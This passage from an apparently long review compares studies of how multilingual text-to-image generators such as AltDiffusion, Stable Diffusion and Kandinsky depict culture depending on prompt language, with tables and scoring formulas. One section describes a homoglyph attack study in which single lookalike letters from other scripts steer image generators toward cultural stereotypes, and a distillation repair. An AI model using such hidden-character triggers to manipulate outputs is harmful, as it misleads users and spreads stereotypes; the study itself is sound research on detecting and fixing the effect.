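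In English, FLUX was slightly better than AltDiffusion on this landmark score (0.57 against 0.52 with detailed prompts). Two annotators who checked 300 pictures found wrong backgrounds in 55 of 75 from AltDiffusion and 38 of 75 from FLUX with detailed prompts. Most of AltDiffusion's faults were in backgrounds and bodies, and only two of its 75 pictures from detailed prompts had cultural errors. But landmarks like the Taj Mahal have well-known English names, so this is an easier test than Chinese painters.

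Li, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation*, attached M-CLIP to a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator that makes a picture in one pass, and trained it on English captions only. They then gave the system captions that people had written in other languages, either in the original or translated into English by Amazon Translate.

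The two methods scored almost the same. FID, where lower is better, was 15.57 with the original Chinese captions and 15.64 with translations. The corresponding scores were 16.98 and 17.03 for German, and averaged 30.80 and 30.82 across five other languages. Both methods did worse on the Chinese test images than captions written for those images by English speakers, which scored 14.35.

Finnish was the exception, with 25.78 for the originals and 26.67 for the translations. The Finnish captions came from the web and often contained names, such as Messi, where the Chinese and German sets had general words like "a football player". This fits the argument about names, though Finnish may simply be harder to translate.

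Li and colleagues also combined translation with the multilingual encoder. A small trained module added information from 12 English translations to M-CLIP's vector for the original caption. In Chinese, this lowered FID from 15.57 to 14.52 without changing the generator. Some of the gain may have come from the module's training on about 11,000 Chinese-captioned images, but the gain shrank when the module received only one translation, so the translations evidently contributed.

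The best independent evidence on named cultural subjects comes from Ma and colleagues. They collected 200 prompts in each of five languages, mostly using ChatGPT, about local subjects such as food, buildings and clothing. A different CLIP model scored the pictures for each language, so the scores can be compared only within a language.

| System | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Italian | Russian |
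|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.169 | 0.289 | 0.190 | 0.356 | 0.491 |
| AltDiffusion, 18 languages | 0.217 | 0.301 | 0.192 | 0.350 | 0.473 |
| Google Translate, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.238 | 0.296 | 0.203 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| Multilingual CLIP and adapter, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.216 | 0.386 | 0.467 |

AltDiffusion beat translation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Chinese and Japanese, the two languages where it did best on MC-18. It was barely ahead in Korean and lost in Italian and Russian. With Stable Diffusion XL, translation beat AltDiffusion in every language except Japanese. In Chinese, switching to Stable Diffusion XL raised translation's score by 0.070, more than AltDiffusion's earlier lead of 0.049. A user who wants a recognisable Chinese dish would probably gain more from a better generator than from a multilingual encoder.

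The last two rows use the frozen U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL. One translates the prompts with Google Translate, and the other encodes them with a multilingual CLIP and an adapter trained only on English text. The multilingual encoder did better in four languages out of five, but the gaps are small enough that another 200 prompts might change some of them. The smallest gap, 0.002, is for Chinese, the language that the standard examples of mistranslation come from.

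The Chinese system that Ma and colleagues built with Chinese CLIP and native captions did better than translation with the same U-Net, scoring 0.261 against 0.238. The scores may be biased towards this system, because the model used as the judge was also a CLIP trained on Chinese.

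## What do they draw when the prompt names no culture?

A prompt containing only 婚礼 (wedding) tests whether the language alone changes the cultural default, because it doesn't specify a culture the way a prompt for a painting by Qi Baishi does.

Two studies have tested AltDiffusion this way. In both, its pictures sometimes matched the culture of the prompt's language, and did so much more often when the prompt also named the culture.

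### Two hundred concepts in ten languages

In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) took 200 concepts from research on cultural values. "Heaven", for example, comes from a World Values Survey question about whether people believe in it. Most of the concepts are ordinary words such as "wedding", "food" and "city", though a few, such as "Hinduism" and "baseball", already suggest a culture.

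The team put the concepts into five kinds of prompt and gave them to six generators, some of which received only three of the five kinds. For food and Russian, the prompts were:

- "a photo of food"
- the same phrase entirely in Russian
- "a photo of еда", with only the concept translated
- "a photo of Russian food"
- "a photo of food" followed by a meaningless string of Russian letters

The two translated prompts name no nation, so they test the default. Each generator drew four pictures per prompt, and OpenCLIP compared every picture with ten sentences of the form "a photo with Spanish style", one for each language in the study. The national association score turns the ten similarities s into shares that add up to one:

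NA_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here k is one of the ten nations. Averaging these shares over all the pictures for one language shows which nation OpenCLIP associates with them most. Ventura and colleagues counted a language as correct if its own nation had the largest average share. An accuracy of 0.5 therefore means that five of the ten languages were counted as correct, not that half of the pictures were.

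The published text gives AltDiffusion-m9 an accuracy of 0.8 with translated concepts and 0.5 with the nation named in English, which contradicts its conclusion that naming the nation helps. The 2023 preprint by Ventura and colleagues has the two figures the other way round. It also reports the sum of the ten correct shares, which shows that the preprint's order is correct. The table below follows the preprint and divides that sum by ten. A generator whose pictures showed no sign of the language would average 0.10.

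| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2.1: languages correct | Stable Diffusion 2.1: average correct share | AltDiffusion-m9: languages correct | AltDiffusion-m9: average correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept translated | 10 of 10 | 0.66 | 5 of 10 | 0.20 |
| Nation named in English | 10 of 10 | 0.67 | 8 of 10 | 0.47 |

With translated concepts, OpenCLIP matched AltDiffusion's images to the wrong culture for five languages, and each time that culture was American or German. English anchoring predicts the American results. The German results are harder to interpret, because OpenCLIP may give "German style" a high score for any ordinary European street or office. Scoring photographs with no obvious nationality would have shown whether it does.

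The prompts may also have made AltDiffusion look more American than it is. These figures come from prompts like "a photo of еда", where three of the four words are English. AltDiffusion's encoder handles English well, so those words could pull the whole embedding towards the English default. Ventura and colleagues left fully translated prompts out of this comparison after an initial check found consistent results, but they don't give accuracies for those prompts.

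### Languages the encoder had not learned

AltDiffusion-m9's nine languages do not include German, Greek, Hebrew or Hindi. Ventura and colleagues counted a language as covered if the encoder's vocabulary contained its letters, and XLM-R's vocabulary contains the letters of about 100 languages. However, a model can split a Greek word into pieces without having learned what the word means.

However, missing languages can't account for all of AltDiffusion's errors. It got five languages wrong with translated concepts, but only four of the ten were missing from its training.

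Another measure used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, to identify the country each picture came from, taking the majority answer for each set of four. The table shows, for each language, the share of sets for which that answer was right.

| Language | In m9's training | AltDiffusion-m9 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Yes | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
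| Russian | Yes | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Chinese | Yes | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| English | Yes | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Spanish | Yes | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Arabic | Yes | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Hindi | No | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| German | No | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Greek | No | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Hebrew | No | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

These scores seem to cover three kinds of prompt, including the one that names the nation. The paper's text describes them that way, and the fractions fit roughly three sets of pictures per concept, although the published caption attributes the scores to translated prompts alone. They are best read as a measure of how visibly each generator's pictures reflect a culture, whether or not the prompt names it.

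Stable Diffusion 1.4, m9's starting point, is the closest comparison. Across the five languages other than English that m9 was trained on, m9 averages 0.25 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.50. Across the four languages it wasn't trained on, the averages are 0.28 and 0.51. The gap is about the same in both groups, so m9's lack of training in some languages doesn't explain why its pictures show less of the prompt's culture. French is the only trained language in which m9 did slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

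The English scores are surprisingly low for generators whose default is supposed to be American or close to it. BLIP-2 recognised only 13% of AltDiffusion's sets and 20% of Stable Diffusion's as American. Ventura and colleagues suggest that English is so common in the training data that it no longer signals any particular culture. American clothes and streets are also familiar in much of the world, so a judge may see nothing national in them and count the English default as culturally neutral.

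The level of the scores depends heavily on the judge. Ventura and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 Vision for 12 of the concepts in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. It recognised the intended culture in 81% of cases for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 69% for DALL-E 2 and 58% for AltDiffusion. BLIP-2's figures for the same pictures were 57%, 51% and 27%. AltDiffusion's Chinese pictures scored 83% with GPT-4 Vision and 22% with BLIP-2. Both judges rank the generators in the same order, and neither is OpenCLIP, which might favour Stable Diffusion 2.1 because that generator uses an OpenCLIP text encoder.

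### Why Stable Diffusion came out ahead

A generator with an English encoder marks Russian or Arabic culture more clearly than one built for those languages. Ventura and colleagues attribute this to how the encoders were trained. AltDiffusion's encoder is explicitly multilingual, meaning that its training brought equivalent words in different languages close together. CLIP is only implicitly multilingual, because its training data included some foreign text but it was not trained to match that text to English. A Russian word in CLIP therefore stays near other Russian text, and the U-Net can use that association when generating the image.

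This explanation agrees with what distillation does to an encoder, but it doesn't fit the other generators in the study. Ventura and colleagues also class DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5, as explicitly multilingual, and it has the highest average on the BLIP-2 measure (0.53). A generator that combines the language model Llama 2 with the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 counts as implicit, yet it averages only 0.29, barely above AltDiffusion's 0.25. Ventura and colleagues do report that DeepFloyd's pictures differed little between languages on scales such as modern versus ancient. The explanation is probably right for AltDiffusion, whose encoder learned by imitating English CLIP, but there are too many exceptions among the six generators for it to be a general rule about multilingual encoders.

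Stable Diffusion's lead also overstates its ability, because it often draws features of the culture without depicting what the word means. Saxon and Wang's test had already shown that it handles Chinese nouns poorly. Ventura and colleagues found that pictures matched the concept less well the more foreign text a prompt contained. Even one Arabic or Russian letter after "a photo of a king" was enough to give Stable Diffusion's king features of that culture.

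They then searched for the meaningless strings with the strongest effect. For six concepts, the best strings of Chinese characters or Hindi letters produced the intended national association every time, and the best strings of Arabic letters did so 83% of the time. Each rate matched that of naming the nation in English. The search had optimised the strings to match OpenCLIP's representation of a national style, so their success on OpenCLIP's own score is partly built in. But because the strings have no meaning, the effect must come from their surface form and can't come from knowledge of what a word refers to in that culture. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) call the general tendency "Surface-over-Semantics".

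AltDiffusion's high score in Hindi may have a similar explanation. In *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages*, Mittal, Sudan and colleagues (2024) prompted image generators with captions of everyday photographs, in English and in machine translations into 30 Indic languages. A captioning program described each generated picture, and the researchers measured how closely the description matched the original English caption. The scores below are out of 100 and cover a set of prompts that all four generators in the study received.

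| Generator | English | Hindi | Tamil | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 65 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| AltDiffusion | 58 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| Midjourney | 64 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| DALL-E 3 | 66 | 64 | 54 | 61 |

AltDiffusion did no better in Hindi than in Odia (19), which neither of its releases covers, so the study probably used m9, which doesn't cover Hindi either. Mittal and colleagues also noticed that the two open generators, Stable Diffusion and AltDiffusion, produced an overwhelming number of Asian women and couples. A judge that checks only where a picture comes from can mark such a picture correct even if the caption described something else.

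The default has changed only if the picture shows a wedding and the wedding looks Indian. Stable Diffusion meets only the cultural condition, in all ten languages. AltDiffusion's pictures match the words of the prompt better, at least in the languages it was trained on, but they look more American. This trade-off is roughly what English anchoring predicts.

### CultureBench

Ventura and colleagues tested the smaller AltDiffusion with mixed-language prompts. Shi and colleagues avoided both problems with CultureBench, a set of 7,932 photographs from 15 language groups. They cite the 18-language AltDiffusion, which covers all 15, and their prompts are whole sentences in each group's language.

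Each photograph has two captions, one with a "culture-style modifier" such as "Japanese-style" and a "noun-only" version without it. A generator draws a picture from the caption, and two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose one of 15 cultural labels or "unrecognisable". The score is the percentage of pictures given the label that matches the prompt's language. Guessing at random among the 16 answers would score about 6%.

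The table shows results for noun-only prompts, including scores from the preference model ImageReward. The last column comes from a separate check with 100 captions from outside CultureBench.

| Generator | CultureBench, % correct | CultureBench, ImageReward | Outside captions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 9.36 | −1.82 | 10 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.83 | −0.88 | 17 |
| Show-o2 | 16.43 | −0.91 | 15 |
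| PEA-Diffusion | 21.65 | −0.65 | 15 |
| AltDiffusion | 23.05 | −0.11 | 15 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 25.13 | −1.01 | 17 |

AltDiffusion's score is well above chance and more than twice that of Stable Diffusion XL. This suggests that its default changes somewhat with the language, which would not happen if its encoder were a perfect copy of English CLIP. Still, about three quarters of its pictures didn't look to the judges like the culture they were supposed to show.

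Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored slightly higher without a multilingual CLIP encoder, but the CultureBench test set has only about 1,600 captions, so the two-point gap could be due to chance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also had a far lower ImageReward score than AltDiffusion, so it probably followed the prompts less closely. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave a similar result, with images that showed clear signs of the prompt's language even when the model had captured little of the text's meaning.

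Shi and colleagues then gave AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion the captions with the cultural modifier. AltDiffusion's score rose from 23.05 to 44.39 and PEA-Diffusion's from 21.65 to 35.62. Adding a phrase such as "Chinese-style" raised AltDiffusion's score by about 21 points, which is more than the roughly 17 points it gained over chance (about 6) when the whole prompt was written in Chinese without the phrase.

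Even the 17 points credited to language are probably too many, because some noun-only captions still contain strong cultural cues. In one published example, Shi and colleagues shortened a Chinese caption by removing "Chinese-style" and a remark about the garden's elegance. The remaining text describes classical waterside pavilions with upturned eaves, and an English-only generator would very likely draw something Chinese from its English translation. A shortened Ukrainian caption no longer names the bandura, a national instrument, but still describes a woman holding a "traditional zither".

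The outside captions seem closer to a real test of the default. The published examples include "an elegant dress" in French and "a wood carving exhibit" in Chinese. AltDiffusion's score on the outside captions fell to 15, which is still above chance but level with PEA-Diffusion and Show-o2 and slightly below FLUX. With 100 captions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the scores are too close to rank the models, but AltDiffusion no longer has a large lead over English-centred generators.

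### The missing English comparison

Shi and colleagues conclude that multilingual generators often produce "culturally neutral or English-biased" pictures. We can't tell from their scores which of the two occurred, because English is not one of the 15 languages in CultureBench and the judges have no American or British label to choose. If a Turkish prompt produces an American kitchen, the judges have to call it German, French or unrecognisable, and it counts as an error just as a kitchen with no national character would.

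Testing the same nouns in every language would solve much of this. Suppose a generator ignores the language of the prompt completely. It then draws the same mix of pictures for a given noun in all 15 languages. If the judge gives label k to a share q_k of those pictures, the accuracy across the 15 languages is

(1/15) · Σ_k q_k ≤ 1/15

because the shares add up to one at most. This holds however biased the judge is. A judge that calls everything Italian will be right for the Italian prompts and wrong for the other fourteen. Any score reliably above 6.7% would then have to come from the language. CultureBench doesn't have this property, because its captions describe photographs collected separately for each culture. The Chinese prompts mention pavilions and the Italian ones noodles, so a generator that ignored language could still beat 6.7%.

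Adding English to such a test would directly measure anchoring. The pictures from the Turkish prompts could be compared with pictures for the same nouns in English and with pictures for prompts that name Turkey, to see which they resemble more. The audit of commercial services by Urman and colleagues is close to this design, with 280 everyday prompts in English and translations into 14 other languages. But every prompt in another language also names a country, so the audit can't show the effect of language alone.

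Ventura and colleagues use the same concepts in English and nine other languages, so their result is the better evidence for anchoring, even though the model they tested is older. They also measured how far the pictures were from the English concept. AltDiffusion's pictures were farthest from it in Hebrew, and those pictures almost never looked Israeli either. A large distance can mean that the generator drew another culture's version of the concept or that it failed to draw the concept, and in Hebrew failure is much more likely.

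Both studies also treat each language as a single culture. Ventura and colleagues use Spain as the nation for Spanish and "Hindi" as the nation for Hindi, which gives prompts like "a photo of Hindi food". Their main score has no Mexican or Argentinian option, although they tried adding such nations in a separate analysis of Stable Diffusion. CultureBench uses one label for the whole Arab world. The benchmark's description assigns French to parts of Africa, but the answer sheet for its human raters has "France". Most Spanish speakers live in the Americas, yet a Spanish prompt that produces a convincing Mexican wedding would count as a failure under either scoring rule.

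This makes the scores for Spanish, Portuguese, French and Arabic hard to interpret, and some of them impossible to maximise honestly. In Spanish, a generator would score far higher by putting a flamenco dancer behind every wedding couple than by drawing weddings in proportion to where Spanish speakers live.

### Is the knowledge missing or inactive?

When a generator draws a bare noun without any cultural character, it may never have learned what a particular culture's version looks like, or it may have learned this but draw that version only when asked. Shi and colleagues argue for the second explanation, which they call insufficient activation.

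Their main evidence is the rise in scores when they add a modifier. AltDiffusion can draw a Chinese-looking pavilion from the phrase "Chinese-style" only if it has already learned what that phrase refers to. Similarly, Ventura and colleagues found that naming the nation in English raised AltDiffusion's average correct share from 0.20 to 0.47. Both results fit Ye and colleagues' conclusion that training on multilingual data can add culture-specific concepts to a model. But adding these concepts evidently doesn't make the model use them when the prompt names no culture.

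Shi and colleagues also looked for the knowledge inside the models by comparing the text encoder's activity for captions with and without the modifier. They found a small group of units in one layer that responded strongly to the modifier. They then switched those units off and gave the models captions that named the culture.

| Units switched off | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.54 | 35.62 |
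| The same number at random | 42.45 | 33.04 |
| The culture-sensitive units | 12.04 | 7.65 |

The units clearly help put the culture into the picture. But switching them off lowered the scores well below about 23 and 22, the level for noun-only captions, so it appears to have done more than cancel the modifier. The units may also carry cues from the rest of the caption, such as the upturned eaves, or switching them off may damage the pictures in other ways. Switching off random units is a weak control for such damage, because many of them may do little for any given prompt.

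More importantly, the experiment shows how the phrase "Chinese-style" reaches the picture, and the encoder could pass that phrase on without connecting the bare word 婚礼 to Chinese weddings. Shi and colleagues provide better evidence by amplifying the units for an English prompt that asks for traditional clothing but names no culture. They got recognisably Chinese, French or Ukrainian results from the same starting noise. They show only a few examples, but these mean the U-Net could already draw these styles.

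Calling the whole shortfall "inactive" is still generous. Even when the caption named the culture, the judges failed to recognise it in more than half of AltDiffusion's pictures. Some of those failures must be the judges' mistakes. Shi and colleagues report that their automatic judge was right 91.6% of the time, close to the 94.2% of human experts, but in that test it only had to pick which of four real photographs matched a given culture. Choosing among 16 answers for one generated picture is much harder, and even a real silver milk jug from Poland may not be recognisably Polish.

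Ventura and colleagues roughly estimated how much of the shortfall comes from the BLIP-2 judge. For six concepts, they ran the same test on real photographs from image searches that named the nation, such as "Spanish king". The judge identified the origin of these photographs 25% more often on average than that of generated pictures. The photographs also scored far below perfect, so the judge accounts for part of the shortfall, but the generators evidently draw these cultures less recognisably than photographs show them.

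The answer probably also differs between cultures. All 15 groups in CultureBench have large numbers of photographs online, and their languages are all among AltDiffusion's 18. One would therefore expect these to be the cultures that a generator is most likely to be able to draw but not draw by default. Bayramli and colleagues named the country in every prompt, and the generators still often failed to draw its buildings, clothing and food. They failed more often for underrepresented countries, although the difference was not statistically significant. If a generator can't draw a country's clothing even when the prompt names the country, making it more responsive to the prompt's language would not help much.

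## When the image follows the prompt's language, is that culture or stereotype?

Making a generator respond more to the prompt's language helps only if it responds sensibly. An illustrator in Seoul who is asked in Korean to draw a wedding will probably draw a Korean one, but will draw a German one if the client asks for it. Generators with English-centred encoders also tend to draw Korean-looking pictures from Korean text, but a single stray Korean letter can be enough to cause this, and naming another country in the prompt often doesn't prevent it.

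### One foreign letter in an English prompt

The Latin A, the Greek Α and the Cyrillic А look almost the same, but a computer stores them as different characters. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) swapped single letters in English prompts for lookalikes from other scripts. When they replaced the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a similar character from the Korean, Arabic or Oriya script (Oriya is used in India), DALL-E 2 drew women with the stereotypical features, clothes and jewellery of the matching culture. A Greek letter at the start of "A city in bright sunshine" produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which look like Athens.

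To measure the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team wrote ten prompts each about people, buildings and other subjects such as food and religion. Each prompt had a gap, as in "A small # town". They generated ten pictures with the gap closed and ten with the foreign letter in it, using the same starting noise. OpenCLIP then compared each picture with a sentence that names the expected culture, here "A small Greek town". The measure, called relative bias, is

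(1/N) Σᵢ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the sentence naming the culture, xᵢ is the picture from the plain prompt, x̃ᵢ is the picture from the prompt with the letter, and S is cosine similarity. If the letter raised the similarity from 0.20 to 0.25 (invented numbers), the relative bias would be 25%.

The Greek letter mainly changed buildings, while the Korean and African letters strongly affected how people were depicted. The Arabic letter changed all three groups of pictures, and the Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall. These effects can fade in longer prompts, and a celebrity's name can suppress them.

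None of these letters adds meaning to the prompt, so the models must have learned the associations from captions containing such letters. The letter ọ, for example, is used in Vietnamese and several African languages. It made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African.

Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to CLIP's text encoder, where the vectors for single characters cluster by script. They subtracted a Latin letter's vector from a Korean character's and added the difference to the embedding of an English prompt with no Korean characters. Stable Diffusion then generated images that looked Korean.

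They also checked whether M-CLIP has the same associations. For each of a set of words w, some tied to Greek culture and some to Western culture, let a(w) be its average similarity to Greek letters minus its average similarity to Latin letters. The effect size is

d = [mean of a(w) over Greek words − mean of a(w) over Western words] / standard deviation of a(w) over all the words

which can reach about 2 when the two groups separate perfectly.

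| Script | CLIP | M-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five of CLIP's associations are statistically significant, but none of M-CLIP's are. A test this small could miss a weak association, but three of M-CLIP's five values are negative, so they show no sign of a general tendency. The comparison covers only text vectors and includes no images generated with M-CLIP.

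### Why translated captions break the link

Struppek and colleagues conclude that explicit multilingual training may reduce the effect. A more specific cause is probably how M-CLIP's captions were put into different languages.

OpenAI collected CLIP's captions with English search terms, so Greek letters must have been rare in them, and many captions that had them presumably came with pictures of Greece. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the captions containing a Greek letter describe pictures of Greece, compared with one in 200 of all captions. A Greek letter then makes a picture of Greece 100 times as likely. Contrastive training lowers its loss by moving any text with a Greek letter towards those pictures.

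M-CLIP's developers translated English captions into dozens of languages, choosing the language at random in the first version. With random assignment, about one in 200 Greek captions is about Greece, the same share as in every other language, so the script gives no information about where a picture comes from. Captions written by Greek speakers would link the language to the place, because people in Greece mostly photograph Greece. That link would be more useful if the encoder also captured what the words mean.

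A second experiment by Struppek and colleagues supports this account, although they designed it as a repair. They made a copy E′ of CLIP's text encoder E, kept E frozen, and trained E′ to minimise

−cos(E(z), E′(z)) − Σ_h cos(E(z′), E′(z′ ⊕ h))

averaged over English prompts z and z′, where z′ ⊕ h is the prompt z′ with one letter replaced by its foreign lookalike h. This is Reimers and Gurevych's distillation loss with cosines in place of squared distances and a misspelt English sentence in place of the translation.

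After 500 steps, nearly all of the relative bias for the five trained letters had disappeared. The U-Net was unchanged, so the reduction must have come from the encoder. Image quality barely changed, with FID rising from 17.05 to 17.22. The repaired encoder treats a prompt containing a Greek letter like the plain English prompt, so the pictures return to the English default.

### Naming one culture in the language of another

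Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested what happens when the language of a whole prompt conflicts with its meaning. They combined 171 cultural identities, from Afghan to Zimbabwean, with "person", "woman" and "man" in three phrasings, such as "A photo of a German woman", which gave 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers checked and corrected machine translations into 13 other languages. Seven generators each produced one image per prompt in every language, about 150,000 in all.

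The Surface-over-Semantics score, or SoS, measures whether a picture follows the named identity or the prompt's language:

SoS = cos(sem_c, e) − cos(sur_l, e)

Here e is the picture's vector from a CLIP image encoder. The reference vector sem_c is the average over all pictures from prompts that name identity c, and sur_l is the average over all pictures from prompts in language l, whatever identity they name. Both averages include pictures from all seven generators. The score for each combination of generator, identity and language is the mean over the nine prompts.

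A picture's score is its similarity to the average picture of the identity in the prompt, minus its similarity to the average picture from prompts in the same language. A positive score means that the picture is closer to the identity than to the language, and a negative score means the reverse. In an invented example, two generators receive the Finnish for "a photo of an Ethiopian man". The first generator's picture has a similarity of 0.70 to the average Ethiopian picture and 0.58 to the average picture from Finnish prompts, so it scores 0.12. The second generator draws a pale man in a snowy forest, with similarities of 0.52 and 0.69, so its picture scores −0.17.

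AltDiffusion-m9 was the only generator with a positive mean, 0.05. Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest, −0.048, and Kandinsky 2.1 was close at −0.043. Kandinsky 3, a successor that uses a language model as its text encoder, averaged −0.007. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev also had negative means.

AltDiffusion-m9 followed the prompt's language instead of the identity in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, none of which it was trained on. It wasn't trained on German or Turkish either, but Holtermann and colleagues don't report them as exceptions. They list German as one of the model's languages, but it belongs to the 18-language version. XLM-R's pretraining and the similarity between languages may therefore be enough for the model to follow the identity in some languages that m9's training left out.

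Every generator except AltDiffusion showed a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages, and some in as many as six. The study calls a tendency strong if the median score is in the lowest quarter of all 98 combinations of generator and language, so about 25 combinations had to qualify, however small the effect. The informative result is that AltDiffusion accounts for at most one of them.

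The pooled averages could also make AltDiffusion look better than it is. Six-sevenths of the average Chinese-prompt picture comes from other generators, so the score would partly miss a Chinese look that only AltDiffusion produces. But when the team plotted the picture vectors in two dimensions, AltDiffusion's mostly did not cluster by prompt language, except for small groups for languages such as Amharic and Finnish. Stable Diffusion 3 had clearly separate clusters for Arabic, Amharic, Hindi and Turkish. Its Chinese, Japanese and Korean pictures overlapped, which suggests a generic East Asian look more than knowledge of three cultures.

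### How far to trust the score

Three people, with Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds, checked the score on 450 pictures. For each picture, they chose among five cultures: the one named in the prompt, one matching the prompt's language and three picked at random. The score matched their majority choice for 74.0% of pictures, and for 79.1% without English prompts. A simpler method, which compares the picture with a sentence naming each culture, reached 78.2% and 76.3% respectively.

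The SoS score was especially good at identifying pictures that follow the language, with 94.8% of its surface labels correct. For English and French prompts, though, it agreed with the raters only 51% and 53% of the time. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that pictures from English prompts vary too much to have a useful average. The score is therefore least reliable for English, whose defaults the other languages may be copying.

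The overall pattern doesn't seem to depend on CLIP. Holtermann and colleagues repeated the analysis with DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, and got similar results. They also tested houses instead of people in seven languages, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.876.

### Where the surface effect appears in the encoder

The team then took the prompt's representation from every fourth layer of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3 and gave it to the image network as if it were the final output. Pictures based on early layers followed the language only slightly, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and those based on later layers followed it more. From layer 20 of Kandinsky 3's encoder, scores for European languages moved back towards zero, while those for most Asian languages became more negative.

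Holtermann and colleagues argue that an encoder trained too little on a language relies on surface cues, and that the later layers, where most of the meaning takes shape, strengthen those cues. This fits the split between European and Asian languages. But images made from early layers are often close to visual noise, so their scores may be mild only because the images contain little to detect. Neither encoder is a distilled multilingual CLIP, so the experiment doesn't show at which layer AltDiffusion's encoder prioritizes the named identity.

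### What the language adds to the picture

Holtermann and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each picture, then looked for words that were unusually common in the descriptions for one language and generator. They compared these words with visual stereotypes from SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about national and cultural groups. The study highlights FLUX's pictures from Chinese prompts, which covered 61.9% of the stereotypes listed for Chinese people.

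That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. FLUX matched 13 of the list's 21 terms. Along with "rice" and "dirty", the list includes "girl", "bright", "clear" and "chinese", which could describe ordinary pictures. The Finnish list has only one term, "sauna", and FLUX scored zero on it.

The descriptions themselves are more revealing:

- Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68% of its pictures from Finnish prompts, often as snowy forests.
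- More than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had descriptions with terms such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush".
- For Chinese prompts, 24.7% of the descriptions of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures mentioned blood.
- In six Asian and African languages, terms such as "butterflies" and "dreamlike" were common in descriptions of Kandinsky 3's pictures, at over 30%.
- AltDiffusion's pictures from Hindi prompts still included saris in more than 16% of cases.

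Each of these prompts asked for a person and named that person's identity. A snowy forest around a Brazilian woman isn't Finnish culture in any useful sense, even if Finland has many snowy forests. Blood and butterflies have no plausible connection with the languages, and look like what a generator produces when it fails to process the text.

Kandinsky 3's near-zero mean is therefore probably misleading. A picture of butterflies may resemble neither the average Ethiopian person nor the average picture from Amharic prompts, and two low similarities give a score close to zero. The mean alone can't distinguish this failure from a balance between language and identity.

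A positive score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. If a generator put every Afghan man in a turban, its pictures could match the average Afghan picture closely. Holtermann and colleagues saw a related problem in Stable Diffusion 3, whose scores ranged widely in both directions. They suspect that the model exaggerates whichever cue it follows.

### The same property with no culture named

AltDiffusion's positive mean is expected from distillation, because a well-trained student encoder gives the Chinese for "an Ethiopian man" nearly the same vector as the English phrase. This copying keeps the prompt's language from changing a named identity, but it can also remove local character from the image when the prompt names no culture, as with 婚礼 (wedding).

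The two existing versions of this test ranked the same two models in opposite orders, although each model was consistent in how much weight it gave the prompt's language. Ventura and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 followed the language more than AltDiffusion-m9 did when the prompt named no nation. In the SoS study, where the prompt named a culture, AltDiffusion followed that culture, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to follow the language.

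This is good evidence for a trade-off between these two generators, but it doesn't prove that every encoder must make it. An encoder could learn from native captions that 婚礼 usually goes with Chinese weddings and that the Chinese phrase for "German wedding" goes with German ones. It would then follow the named culture and still change the default. The result also can't be attributed to distillation alone, because AltDiffusion's developers retrained part of the U-Net on captions in several languages.

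### Why Kandinsky 2.1 differs

Kandinsky 2.1 uses M-CLIP, which showed no significant link between script and culture in a test by Struppek and colleagues. Even so, Kandinsky's images followed the prompt's language almost as strongly as Stable Diffusion XL's did.

The most likely reason is that it also contains English CLIP. If its developers' paper describes the image prior correctly, English CLIP processes the prompt before the prior predicts an image vector. Holtermann and colleagues list the English encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14, in which Struppek and colleagues found strong script associations. The U-Net could then receive a Chinese prompt's meaning from M-CLIP and a vaguely Chinese image vector from the prior.

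Language coverage could also matter, since the mean covers 14 languages and Kandinsky 2.1 officially supports only Russian and English. Its U-Net may have had less training on other languages than AltDiffusion's, which was trained on captions in nine languages.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving English CLIP the English translation and M-CLIP the Chinese prompt, then swapping the prompts. If the surface effect appeared only when English CLIP received the Chinese prompt, the English encoder would be the cause. The SoS study compares complete generators and doesn't include this test.

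### Newer generators

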